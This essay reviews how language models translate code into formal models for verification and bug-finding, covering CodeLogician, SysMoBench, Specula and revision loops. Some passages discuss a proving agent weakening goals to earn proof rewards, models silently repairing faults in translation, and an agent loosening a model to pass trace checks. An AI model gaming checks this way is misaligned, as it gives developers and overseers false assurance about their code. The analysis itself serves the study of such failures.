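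The designers gave part of a more detailed description as a diagram, which Cohn had to translate into logic. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, then derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version. She noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description unsystematically. The project also revealed errors in the designers' own formal descriptions. None of these appeared in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents.

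Cohn concluded that nobody should call a system "verified" without stating the level of description and the assumptions. Her swapped lines also show that an expert working slowly on a single design can make a translation error that the proofs don't reveal. A language model makes far more translations of this kind.

### One author for the formal model, the goal and the proof

Tolmach and Klaus restate the argument for programs that language models verify. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they gain if customers believe that expert review is still necessary. They accept that the method finds real bugs, and their objection concerns proofs. If a language model writes the formal model, the goal and the proof, and nobody reviews the formal model or the goal, both of those can be wrong without any sign of trouble. In one of their examples, a language model wrongly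 assumes that a callback (a function that one program hands to another to call later) never re-enters, meaning that it never starts the original operation again before that operation has finished.

Suppose a payment service holds $100 for a customer. Its withdrawal function checks the balance, sends the money by calling code the customer supplied, and then sets the balance to zero. If that code requests a second withdrawal before the first has finished, the balance is still $100 and the service pays again.

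A language model that overlooks this possibility will write a formal model in which a withdrawal happens in one uninterrupted step. The same oversight may lead it to write the goal "no withdrawal pays out more than the balance it found", which covers each withdrawal separately. The tool proves the goal, but the service still loses $100. Correcting the formal model alone would not help, because the goal is still true when two withdrawals each found $100 and paid out $100.

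An accountant working from the customer's contract would be more likely to ask the tool to prove that total payments never exceed total deposits. If the formal model is correct, the tool refutes this goal and returns the double payment as a counterexample, but it proves the goal if given the faulty model. Catching the double payment requires both a formal model that allows the interruption and a goal that covers the total.

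De Millo and colleagues had asked for this independence. It matters because the comparison misses a mistake only if both authors make it. If two people each independently misunderstand a point one time in ten, both misunderstand it one time in a hundred. A single author who writes everything misunderstands it one time in ten, and no later step in the proof reveals the mistake. McCarthy recommended redundant specifications for a similar reason. Asking the same language model for a second specification may add less than asking a person, because the model may repeat its misreading.

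Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the goal instead of finding the bug. For example, a sorting function that loses duplicates returns 1, 2 for the list 2, 1, 2. It fails a good goal, which requires the output to be in order and to contain every item as often as the input does. An agent can still finish a proof by requiring only that the output is in order, or by adding the precondition that all items differ. Both proofs are valid, so a reward that counts proofs rewards both fully. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward.

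This problem arises only where the proving agent can change the statement, and the DeepMind and Anthropic projects prevented such changes. A fixed statement can still be weak, so its quality depends on the people who wrote or approved it.

### Reputation and review

Few people who heard that seL4 or CompCert was "formally verified" read the theorem. They assumed it was substantial. Keles explains that this was reasonable because verification was hard work, researchers' reputations depended on it, and other specialists reviewed the results and built further verified systems on them. These specialists formed the kind of community that De Millo and colleagues had said could not form around program proofs. They mostly judged what people had proved and left the proof steps to the checker.

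Keles argues that the volume of AI-written proofs now overwhelms these safeguards, and guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. There are not enough specialists to review it all. The time and money spent on a proof also no longer help show whether the theorem was worth proving. Nobody would spend years proving something trivial about a kernel, but an agent can prove a trivial theorem for very little money and without harm to its reputation.

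Past review did not prevent all bugs in verified systems, as Keles notes. Paulson mentions researchers who tested C compilers and found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert. Those bugs don't contradict CompCert's theorem, but they show that calling a compiler "verified" doesn't mean the theorem covers all of it.

### What the argument refutes

Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to state which properties of which object they verified, along with everything they had to trust. The argument does succeed against the bare phrase, because "the midpoint calculation is verified" suggests that the Java code works. The more precise statement "for integers of unlimited size, if low ≤ high, then low ≤ mid ≤ high" is true, and a Java programmer can see from it that the proof doesn't cover overflow.

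The objections from 1979 and 1988 do not make a precise claim false. Anthropic's no-crash theorems, for example, are limited to a particular binary and a maximum input size, and they assume a stated description of the machine. Fetzer's point that a chip may break still holds, but users of any machine accept that risk. A CodeLogician result can be equally precise if stated as "ImandraX proved this goal about this formal model". It becomes a claim about the Python program only when someone supplies evidence that the program and the model behave alike.

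People can supply some of that evidence by reading the formal model and the goal, although this may be a lot of work. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specification of a real system is often about as large as the system.

Even without a review, a proof about the formal model is some evidence about the program. Its strength depends on how often the translation hides a fault. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs violate a sound goal, and that the tool proves the goal for all 80 good ones. If the translation hides the fault in 5 of the 20 bad programs, the tool reports 85 proofs, of which 5 are misleading. A proof then lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 6%, which is useful but much weaker than a guarantee for every input. If the translation hides the fault in 15 of the bad programs, the tool reports 95 proofs, and a proof lowers the chance of a fault only to about 16%, which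 makes it very weak evidence that the program meets the goal.

The share of faults that translations hide can differ from the share of translations that contain a mistake, because many mistakes don't affect the goal and others make a good program look faulty, which leads someone to investigate. The most harmful habit would be silently correcting the code's faults while translating it. A language model that did this could produce formal models without those faults, and the tool would then prove goals that the code violates.

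## The case for LLM-written formal models as a way to find faults

If a language model silently repairs a fault while translating code into a formal model, a later proof about the formal model will mislead people about the code. The repair does less harm to someone who uses the formal model only to look for bugs, because they just miss that one. On this third view, a formal model doesn't have to match the code throughout. It is useful if it leads people to real faults, since they can check each suspected fault by running the code.

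### One failing input is enough

According to Keles, a proof makes a "forall" claim, which covers every input, so one mistake in the definitions, the formal model or the prover can invalidate it. A bug report makes an "exists" claim, that at least one input makes the program fail, and is short enough for a person to read and confirm. Keles is therefore fairly confident when somebody reports a bug, and much less so when somebody announces a formally verified system.

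A proof about the formal model holds for the code only if the model allows everything the code does. A fault is a single behaviour of the code that breaks the goal. This definition doesn't depend on the model, which is used only to decide where to look for faults.

In Imandra's tutorial example, a programmer who relies on the tool's verdict needs to know how the language model translated both the function and the word "positive". But anyone can check the report "the function returns 0 when x is 0" by running one line of Python, although the programmer still has to decide whether 0 is acceptable.

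Suppose a program contains ten faults that violate its goals. A careless translation into a formal model hides four of them, keeps six and adds three that the program doesn't have. The tool can then find nine faults in the model. Running the counterexamples on the program exposes the three false ones and leaves the developer with six real bugs to fix. The same translation is much less useful to a developer who wants a proof. Once somebody has corrected the nine faults in the model and the six in the program, the tool reports every goal as proved, while four faults remain in the code.

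Keles makes the argument about testing, but it also applies to formal models, because a counterexample becomes an ordinary bug report once the real program fails in the same way. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the verification company &Truth, says that testing and scanning tools find many problems but leave their users unsure whether they have found them all. An LLM-written formal model has the same limit, because when the tool stops returning counterexamples, the program may still have faults that the translation left out of the model.

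### Sixteen fixes from a couple of prompts

In late September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the programming agent Claude Code at Anthropic, posted a result that drew wide attention to this use of formal models. According to Tolmach and Klaus, he used the language model Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The model wrote the formalization in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a sequence of states and suits programs whose parts run at the same time. A couple of short prompts produced 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that appear only when parts of a program run in a particular order. Opus 5.5 was new that week, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated 22 September.

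Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real. The toolkit's developers can judge each of the 16 fixes in the actual code it changes, so the fixes can still have value even if Opus 5.5 left out parts of the toolkit when it formalized the code.

Their account leaves out how many false alarms there were, how many bugs the run missed, how serious the 16 were, and whether Opus 5.5 would have found them simply by reading the code. Cherny works for the company that makes both the language model and the toolkit, so he had good access to people who could judge the fixes, but also a reason to publicise a success.

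The missing count of false alarms matters because someone or something has to dismiss each one. If Opus 5.5 raised 20 suspicions to find 16 bugs, little effort was wasted. If it raised 400, the other 384 had to be dismissed, which would take a person 64 hours at ten minutes each. *Mizzle* (2026), a paper on certifying that bug reports are true, says open-source developers are inundated with spurious reports from LLMs. Some projects, including the data-transfer tool curl, have announced that they will stop paying rewards for bug reports. Race conditions are also an awkward case for Keles's argument because they may occur only under rare timings, so a person who runs the program and sees nothing wrong cannot tell whether the report was false.

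An agent can do some of this checking before a person sees the report. Michael Denyer wrote Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a set of instructions for coding agents, to implement the method Cherny promoted. It directs the agent to trace each counterexample to lines of source code, check whether the settings users receive can lead to it, and try to reproduce it. The agent also plants mistakes to see whether checking each goal exposes them, since a goal that nothing can violate will never reveal a bug. It changes production code only if the user asks.

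### Whether the formal model adds anything

Language models can find bugs just by reading code, so a list of real bugs doesn't show that the formal model helped. Tolmach and Klaus think it does help, because formalizing code forces people and language models to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. If they are right, the language model may find some bugs while writing the formal model, before any tool has searched for a counterexample.

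Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that formal verification of critical parts of Monad exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting. This shows that formal verification can find bugs that a language model's review overlooks. It isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, though, because a list of bugs that the review missed leaves out any that only the review found.

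*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes attest, a tool that has an AI write a TLA+ description from what the code does and then looks for violations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it produced a counterexample that matched an open fault in etcd, a database that copies its data across several machines. The fault entered etcd's public list in April 2026, after Sonnet 4.5's training data ended, so the model could not have learned of the report in training. The match is good evidence that the counterexample was real, but weaker evidence that attest would find unreported faults, because the report already existed when attest produced the counterexample.

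The most detailed case is Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026). Raft is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on a sequence of operations even if some of them fail. Antithesis, which sells software testing, had Claude Fable 5.2 derive TLA+ models from two Raft libraries used in production, etcd's and HashiCorp's. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety goals. The team then alternated between model checking, running the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed either bugs in the code or gaps in the formal model. The first drafts were useful despite being incomplete, because disagreements between the model and the code led to corrections in one or the other.

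In all three cases, the people reporting the success had built the tool or done the verification. None of them gave the same code and budget to a language model without the formal step for comparison. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using LLMs to find logic bugs, which are violations of a program's implicit rules that rarely cause a crash, and found that the simplest worked best. That result is a reason not to assume that writing a formal model first is worth the effort, though it doesn't settle the question.

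The formal language also limits which faults a search can find. Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+ and co-wrote the Antithesis article, responded to the enthusiasm over Cherny's post with a list of properties that TLA+ cannot directly express. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) explains that TLA+ goals apply to each run of a system separately. For example, a phone's energy-saving mode should never use more power than its normal mode. Showing a violation requires comparing two runs with identical actions, one in each mode, so no single run can be a counterexample. TLA+ also cannot directly express statements about real time, such as a limit on response times. Wayne describes ways around some of these limits, but somebody has to know that they are needed.

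### How CodeLogician builds a formal model

Cherny gave Opus 5.5 short prompts that specified little of the method. CodeLogician, the Imandra system from the first section, instead guides the language model through fixed steps. The Python program below, invented for illustration, pays a list of bills from a balance. Its `convert` function comes from an outside currency library.

```python
balance = 0

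# Paying bills never raises the balance
def pay_all(bills):
    global balance
    for b in bills:
        balance = balance - convert(b)
```

The agent starts by reading the source. According to Imandra, it collects variable types, outside libraries and any mathematics that may be hard to formalize, and it can retrieve relevant examples from a curated collection. Python doesn't require programmers to declare types, so the agent may have to infer them. Here it might decide that bills are whole numbers.

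It then rewrites the program in Imandra's language, in which a function cannot change anything outside itself. The Python function changes the global variable `balance`, which is a side effect. In the translation, the old balance becomes an input and the new balance becomes the output. The loop becomes a function that calls itself:

```ocaml
let rec pay_all balance bills =
  match bills with
  | [] -> balance
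  | b :: rest -> pay_all (balance - convert b) rest
```

If no bills are left, the function returns the balance. Otherwise it pays the first bill and calls itself on the rest. The same technique works for larger programs, where the input and output may be a record of everything the program stores. Lin and colleagues trace the technique to work by Robert Boyer and J Moore, and list financial infrastructure and complex hardware among the systems whose verification relied on it.

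The agent can't see the code of `convert`, so it declares the function opaque, recording only that it takes and returns a whole number. The agent can suggest an assumption about the result, or the user can substitute an approximation. Imandra supplies approximations for common mathematical functions, such as a finite sum in place of a sine. ImandraX can prove goals about a formal model that contains opaque functions, but it needs a version without them to run the model and generate tests.

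Next, the agent submits the translation to ImandraX, which accepts it only if the types agree, every name has a definition and every function terminates. Termination matters because the logic treats a definition as an equation. If ImandraX accepted a function defined by f(x) = f(x) + 1, subtracting f(x) from both sides would give 0 = 1, and every goal would be provable. `pay_all` passes the termination check because the list gets shorter with each call. If ImandraX rejects a translation, the language model uses the error message to try again. After three failures, or another limit the user sets, the agent asks a person for help.

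Finally, the agent turns comments into verification goals. For this program, the goal would be that `pay_all balance bills` is at most `balance` for every starting balance and every list of bills. ImandraX would refute it, because if `convert` returns −5 for the only bill, a balance of 0 rises to 5.

After seeing this counterexample, a developer who is looking for faults benefits from checking whether `convert` can return negative amounts before assuming that it can't. If it can, perhaps for refunds, the comment is wrong and the developer has found a discrepancy in the real program. If it can't, the developer can add that as an assumption, and the goal then follows by induction on the list.

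To translate a whole project, CodeLogician works out which files import which others and translates the imported files first. Each formal model becomes part of the context for translating the files that depend on it. When a programmer edits a file, CodeLogician redoes only the affected translations. This saves work, but a mistake in a file that many others import can affect all of their formal models.

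### What checks the translation

Lin and colleagues call the finished formal model functionally equivalent to the source program, by which they mean that both give the same observable outputs for the same inputs, within the part of the program's behaviour that the model covers. They don't prove this or report how often it holds.

ImandraX's acceptance checks examine only the formal model, so a model that misrepresents the program passes if its types agree and its functions terminate. Imandra's tutorial claims more, describing acceptance as a sign of "sufficient information available to eliminate any misunderstandings", but a model can pass with the wrong number type. In one case study, Lin and colleagues examined a program that nets out payments between firms, where rounding errors in Python's floating-point numbers could stop the positions from adding up to zero. A translation that used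 exact numbers would pass every acceptance check but would not contain this fault.

The retries can remove faults too. For example, a Python loop that subtracts 1 from x until x equals 0 never ends if x starts at −1. A faithful translation into a recursive function fails the termination check for the same reason. The language model may then change the stopping condition from "x equals 0" to "x is at most 0". ImandraX accepts the new version, which no longer contains the bug. A person who saw the first rejection could have found the bug. Lin and colleagues observe that type errors in a translation often correspond to logical inconsistencies in the original program. Rejected translations are therefore worth reading to find faults, but an unsupervised agent may discard them.

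CodeLogician offers users ways to compare the formal model with the source. They can ask to approve the rewritten code before the agent continues, inspect the regions of the finished model, or run the tests generated from those regions on the original program. Imandra's description of the full process ends with generating the tests, so the user or another agent has to run them.

### A benchmark whose answers come from the tool

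Lin and colleagues created a benchmark, code-logic-bench, to measure how much CodeLogician improves on a language model's own reading of code. All eight of them work for Imandra, which sells CodeLogician. They have published the data and scripts, so others can repeat the evaluation.

The benchmark contains 50 Python programs that each track a state as it changes over time. They include a warehouse controller, a nuclear reactor safety system and the handshake that starts an encrypted internet connection. Each program comes with three questions, such as how many distinct scenarios it can produce, under what conditions something happens, or whether a safety property can fail. Five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered from the Python code alone. For comparison, CodeLogician translated each program into a formal model, ImandraX analysed it, and a language model wrote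 answers from the results.

Four smaller language models then graded the code-only answers on seven measures, each from 0 to 1. The five models being graded averaged between 0.53 and 0.60. Lin and colleagues give CodeLogician a score of 1.0 and report that it closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points.

CodeLogician scores 1.0 by definition, because its answers are the answer key. The graders scored the other answers by how closely they matched that key. The benchmark therefore cannot detect CodeLogician's translation errors. If CodeLogician dropped a branch in translation, a language model that correctly described the branch would lose marks, and CodeLogician would still score 1.0.

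The lowest average score, 0.186, was for estimating the number of scenarios. The score is 1 / (1 + log₂(d + 1)), where d is the difference between the language model's estimate and the number of regions ImandraX found. A difference of 1 gives a score of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives a third. Under the discount rule from the first section, ImandraX finds four regions, but two of them give the same discount of 10. A reader who understood the rule but counted the three possible discounts would score 0.5. Part of the shortfall from a perfect score may therefore reflect a different way of counting. Lin and colleagues also found that language models missed combinations of conditions by orders of magnitude, which a different way of counting cannot explain. Exhaustive search is well suited to counting these combinations. The language models did best, at 0.746, on following the order and structure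 of a program's branches.

Questions about safety properties are closer to finding faults. In a data-protection program, ImandraX proved that a privacy property always holds, while a language model concluded that it could fail. Lin and colleagues count this as a serious error by the language model. They may be right, but the same disagreement would arise if the Python program had a fault that the translation had fixed. Running the program on a failing input proposed by the language model could show that the property fails. Lin and colleagues plan to supplement the grading with tests generated from the regions, but the formal model would supply the expected outputs for those tests too.

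The code-only scores may also be out of date, since all five language models are older than the Opus 5.5 that Cherny used. None of the seven measures counts confirmed bugs in the Python code, so the 41 to 47 points do not measure how many more faults a developer would find with CodeLogician than with a language model alone.

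## Does the formal model behave as the code does?

CodeLogician's benchmark does not compare the formal models with the running programs. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for eleven real systems. A language model reads each system's source code and writes a formal model in TLA+, one of the two languages in Cherny's experiment. Automatic checks then score the result.

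### Eleven systems and four phases

Four of the systems come from Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust. Three are locks, which keep threads from using the same data at the same time, and the fourth is a buffer that threads share. The other seven are distributed systems, in which several computers work together. They include the Raft implementations of etcd and Redis, and leader election in ZooKeeper, a coordination service. The source code ranges from 175 to 5,360 lines. Each task lists the actions that the formal model must include and the details it should leave out.

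The scoring has four phases:

1. Syntax: a parser checks whether the formal model is valid TLA+.
2. Running: TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, executes the formal model and records which actions it reaches without an error.
3. Conformance: TLC checks whether the formal model allows what the real system did in recorded runs.
4. Invariants: TLC checks the formal model against goals that experts wrote for the system, such as "at most one thread holds the lock".

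The team records runs for the conformance phase by adding logging statements to the real code. The original paper compared whole runs with the formal model. In a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the team describes a finer method. It splits each run into triples of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. In one triple, for example, a lock is free, thread 1 acquires it, and thread 1 then holds it. TLC checks each triple separately to see whether the formal model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second. A check of a whole run stops at the first mismatch, but checking triples also covers the later steps and gives a pass rate for each action.

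Formal models often use different names from the code, so another language model matches the two sets of names. To test this step, Cheng, Tang and colleagues made ten variants of two formal models known to be correct, with different names and levels of detail. They report that the variants received full marks.

### Textbook answers

The team began the project after asking Claude for a formal model of etcd's Raft implementation. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. Language models have seen many TLA+ examples in training, so they can produce a plausible description of a famous protocol without working out how a particular program implements it.

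The May 2026 scores show the same pattern. Leading language models scored near 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on the locks and much worse on the large distributed systems. The 2025 results were even lower. Of four language models that worked directly from etcd's code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance phase, where it scored 7.69%, or one action in thirteen.

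An April 2026 copy of SysMoBench's leaderboard data gives higher scores than the article. The eleven language models that worked without a specialised agent average about 70% on conformance, with GPT-5.4 highest at 88.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest overall score of the eleven, 86.6%. These figures are less reliable than the article's, because one comment in the file labels them placeholders while another cites a results file as their source. Scores for individual systems also differ between the two sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 25% overall on Redis's Raft in the article and 74.8% in the file. All the language models in the file are older than Opus 5.5, which Cherny used.

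The overall score in *SysMoBench* is a poor guide to conformance. According to sys-intelligence's project page, syntax and running count for 15% of the score each, and conformance and invariants for 35% each. A textbook description of Raft that compiles, runs and satisfies Raft's usual invariants could therefore score 65% without matching any of etcd's actions.

### Two errors in ZooKeeper

The SIGOPS article describes two mistakes in a formal model that Claude Sonnet wrote of ZooKeeper's leader election. ZooKeeper's servers send each other votes, and a server can change its vote. Each server stores the votes it receives in a map with one entry per sender, so a new vote overwrites the sender's old one. Claude's model stored them in a set and never removed any, so it kept both votes.

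Suppose servers X, Y and Z hold an election that two votes can win. X votes for itself, and Y votes for X but then switches to Z. In the real program, X then has only its own vote. In the formal model, X also keeps Y's old vote, which gives it a false majority. This behaviour is in M, the behaviours that the formal model allows, but not in C, the behaviours of the real program. It can produce spurious counterexamples, such as an election with two winners. The mistake also means that M doesn't contain all of C, because the formal model has no run in which Y's old vote disappears.

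The second mistake concerns the numbered rounds of an election. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first raises its own round number to 2 and then processes the message. Claude merged these steps into one condition, which lets a server process a message only if the message's round number is no higher than its own. In the formal model, the server in round 1 therefore never processes the message, although real servers do this in every election. M omits what the real server does next, so a tool could prove the goal even if the code had a fault that appears only after a server catches up with a later round.

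Recorded runs can expose both mistakes, because in each case the real system takes a step that the formal model forbids. Recorded runs cannot expose a formal model whose only mistake is to allow steps that the real system never takes. If the formal model let every server vote for any candidate at any time, it would accept every recorded vote. The invariants phase catches some of these extra steps, but only those that break one of the chosen goals.

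The invariants phase also relies on the assumption that the real system satisfies the goals. If a fault in the code violates a goal, a formal model that reproduces the fault loses marks, while one that omits it does not. The conformance phase can catch the omission only if the fault occurred in a recorded run.

Some mismatches may be deliberate simplifications rather than mistakes. In a blog review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), a TLA+ specialist asks whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction, since choosing what to leave out is the hardest part of writing a formal model. Cheng, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a formal model can fail the check because it is less detailed than the logs. Their tasks limit this problem by specifying which actions to include. The two ZooKeeper errors are mistakes regardless of the level of detail, because the formal model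 includes the votes and round numbers but represents them incorrectly.

### Specula's two-way check

The same team built Specula, an agent that writes and repairs TLA+ models. According to the SIGOPS article, it reached full conformance and invariant scores on all the benchmark's tasks. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent also got full marks on five systems outside the benchmark. On those systems, Claude Code averaged 70% on conformance without TLA+ tools and 75% with them.

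Specula records runs of the real program and revises the formal model until the model accepts them. Agents tend to satisfy this check by making the model too permissive. In one case, Specula modelled how the database Kudu copies a log of operations from a leader to its followers. To make a recorded run fit, the agent let a follower replace the end of its log with the contents of the latest message it received. The model then accepted the run, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete entries that the servers had already committed. The real code deletes entries only if they conflict with the message.

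Specula caught this because it also model-checks each repaired version against the protocol's invariants, one of which requires servers to agree on committed entries. The agent loosens the formal model to fit recorded runs and tightens it to satisfy the invariants. In tightening it, the agent can mistakenly remove a fault that the code really has. Another round of trace checking then rejects the change if a recorded run contains the fault.

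A formal model can still be wrong after it has passed trace checking, as Specula's results show. The first version of the formal model needed repair in all 48 systems that Cheng, Su and colleagues examined. Once a formal model had passed, Specula searched it for violations and tried to reproduce each one in the real program. It confirmed 47.5% of them as real bugs. For another 48.8%, it found evidence in the system that the formal model or the goal was wrong.

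The formal models still helped find many bugs. Specula found 249, of which 207 were new, at a median cost of $57 per system. The team has reported 89 of them to developers, who have confirmed 68. Even the imperfect formal models from the 2025 benchmark reproduced known bugs in five systems. On the five systems used for comparison, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code found two without TLA+ tools and three with them. However, Specula's runs cost several times as much, and Claude Code also had to write formal models, so the comparison doesn't show how many bugs ordinary code review would have found for the same money.

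Cheng, Su and colleagues don't claim that a formal model that passes their checks matches the code everywhere. No recorded run covers every path. In one benchmark run, an action of an Asterinas lock got no triples because the code for that action had never executed. Companies can widen coverage by checking runs in production. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) mentions a monitor that compares running network services with their formal specifications in near real time. Such a monitor can catch a mismatch on a rare path only after users have taken that path.

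### Random tests and the 3/n bound

In differential testing, a tester chooses the inputs instead of relying on recordings of what the system happened to do, then runs both the program and the formal model on each input and compares the outputs. Tolmach and Klaus recommend it as a low-effort check for any formal model that can run. The method suits functions with a clear input and output. It is harder to apply to programs whose threads interact, because the same input can produce different results depending on timing.

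If the inputs are random and independent, the tester can say how rare disagreements must be. Let p be the probability that a random input makes the program and the formal model disagree. The probability that n inputs in a row show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that is below 5%, a clean result would be very surprising, so the tester rejects that value of p. The largest value that survives satisfies

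(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

Since ln(1 − p) is never greater than −p, p is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 inputs without a disagreement, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%. After a million, that bound falls to three in a million.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a tester draws pairs of non-negative Java integers uniformly, about half of them trigger the midpoint overflow, but tests on arrays of ordinary size never will. Rare inputs can also matter a great deal. Suppose a program misbehaves for only one of the 4.3 billion 32-bit values. A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of hitting it. It would be true that disagreements are rarer than three in a million, but an attacker who knows the value could still trigger the misbehavior.

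Many fuzzers choose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones. This often finds more disagreements, but the inputs aren't independent, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply. The bound also doesn't apply to tests that a language model has already used to correct its formal model. Those tests would pass even if the corrections fitted only those inputs, so the tester has to draw new inputs.

### Translation rules and refinement proofs

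Tests always leave some inputs untried. Rule-based translation aims to cover every input by using a program that converts each construct of the source language in a fixed way. Aeneas and Hax do this for Rust, and *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies both to cryptographic code. Aeneas turns each Rust function into a Lean function whose result is a value, a failure or non-termination. If an addition overflows, the result is a failure, so a proof that the program works has to show that no addition overflows.

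If the translation rules are correct, the formal model is correct for every program they cover. Developers can prove the rules correct once, by showing that each construct translates correctly and then extending the result to whole programs by induction on their structure, as the CompCert project did for its compiler. Without such a proof, the rules may contain mistakes. Klaus and colleagues cite an outside analysis which found that Hax's output differed from the original Rust's behaviour for certain patterns, and they restricted their own work to simple functions where they consider Hax reliable. As with a shared machine description, correcting a faulty rule fixes every translation that used it.

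Rule-based tools also cannot translate everything. Aeneas handles only part of Rust, and it cannot translate calls to outside libraries or functions written to work with many types of number. When Klaus and colleagues met this problem with `fold_matrix`, a function in the cryptographic library Plonky3, they rewrote its mathematical core by hand as a simpler function on 64-bit numbers and verified that. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the proof covers only the rewritten one. A user of Plonky3 therefore still depends on a translation by hand, though it is short enough to test or review.

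Programmers can avoid translating code into a formal model by writing the program in a form that already has an exact mathematical meaning. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a system whose core consists of explicit steps from one state to the next, so the code for a step also serves as its specification. The core therefore needs no separate formal model, but somebody still has to write and check one for the system's surroundings.

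A formal model that deliberately leaves out detail needs a refinement proof. The prover defines which state of the formal model corresponds to each state of the program. They then show that every starting state of the program corresponds to a starting state of the formal model, and that whenever the program takes a step, the formal model can take a matching step or stay where it is. By induction, every run of the program then corresponds to a run of the formal model, so C lies inside M. SysMoBench's triples test the condition on steps only for recorded steps, while a refinement proof covers every possible step.

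Such a proof would have exposed both ZooKeeper errors. For example, when a server in round 1 processes a message from round 2, the formal model has no matching step, so the proof cannot continue. But refinement still permits the formal model to include behavior that the code lacks, so counterexamples still need checking against the program. The proof also requires a mathematical description of the code, which has to come from a rule-based translator or a description of the machine. seL4's developers connected an abstract specification to C code in this way.

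### Revising until the solver accepts

Many systems, including CodeLogician, send the errors a solver reports back to the language model and let it try again. The new attempt can remove a fault from the formal model that is still in the code.

Suppose a program violates its goal and the solver rejects every faithful translation, but each attempt at translation has a 5% chance of accidentally repairing the fault. If the loop stops at the first translation the solver accepts, the chance of ending with a repaired one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The counterexamples may raise this chance by showing the language model which behaviour to remove.

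VeriSynth contains a loop of this kind. Huang, Jiang and colleagues designed it for programs that execute Ethereum blockchain transactions and produce a cryptographic proof of the result (*Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis*, 2026). If such a program charges the wrong fee, the cryptographic proof certifies that fee. The language model GPT-4o translates the Rust code for each instruction into a script for the solver Z3. The goals come from the known meaning of the instructions, not the code, so a mistake in the code doesn't automatically appear in the goal. If the script fails to run or Z3 finds a counterexample, GPT-4o may revise the script up to three times.

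Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 95 pieces of code. VeriSynth detected 87, compared with 44 for GPT-4o alone and 55 for an existing set of handwritten tests. However, VeriSynth uses a counterexample both as a sign of a bug and as a reason to revise the translation, so those revisions could have erased some of the faults it was supposed to find.

The published figures suggest that faults rarely disappeared through translation or revision. In the full system, 89 of the 95 scripts (93.7%) ran. A fault counts as detected only if its script runs, so six of the eight misses came from scripts that never ran, and at most two faults can have disappeared through translation or revision. With the revisions switched off, only 63 scripts ran, and all 63 produced a counterexample. The revisions therefore helped mainly by getting broken scripts to run, which agrees with Huang and colleagues'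 observation that most revisions fixed syntax and type errors.

But a system that raised an alarm for every script that ran would also have scored 63 out of 63. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues would have to run VeriSynth on correct code and count the false alarms, which they leave to future work. They also limit their guarantee to the parts of the program's state that the formal model includes.

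*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) shows more directly how a revision loop can change the program. Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten Python functions into the language of the verification platform Why3 and wrote their specifications. If Why3 rejected the result, Claude could revise it up to ten times. Its first translation of a binary search failed because of Python's floating-point numbers. Claude tried real numbers, which also failed, and then integers, which Why3 accepted. The proof therefore doesn't cover fractions such as 2.5 or the special floating-point value "not a number". That value is neither less than, equal to nor greater than any number, so a list that contains it can't be properly sorted.

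Claude needed all ten attempts for a function that sums an array. The version that Why3 finally accepted used recursion instead of a loop. Both versions give the same sum for integers, but they might not for floating-point numbers, because rounding depends on the order of addition. In Python, adding 10¹⁶, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 10¹⁶, because each 1 is lost to rounding, but adding them from right to left gives 10¹⁶ + 2. Why3 could not detect these changes because it was never given the Python code.

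A safer loop would let the language model freely correct syntax and type errors that don't alter the program's meaning. After a counterexample, though, the system would first run the original program on the same input. It would revise the formal model only if the program behaves correctly, which shows that the model is wrong; if the program fails too, it would report a bug and leave the model unchanged. Specula does something close to this when it tries to reproduce violations, but neither VeriSynth nor TrustedCode includes this step.

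### Evidence for a particular formal model

If a rule-based tool produced the formal model, a reviewer needs to know how well people have tested or proved the rules, and which parts of the program someone rewrote by hand to fit them. If a language model wrote the formal model, a refinement proof would settle whether the code does only what the formal model allows, provided that the proof's own description of the code is accurate. Most projects won't pay for such a proof, so they will have to rely on tests.

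Those tests are much more informative if the developers publish how many recorded steps they checked for each action, including actions with none, and how they drew any random inputs. The final round should use runs and inputs that the language model did not see while revising. Developers should also keep the versions that the solver rejected for reviewers to read.

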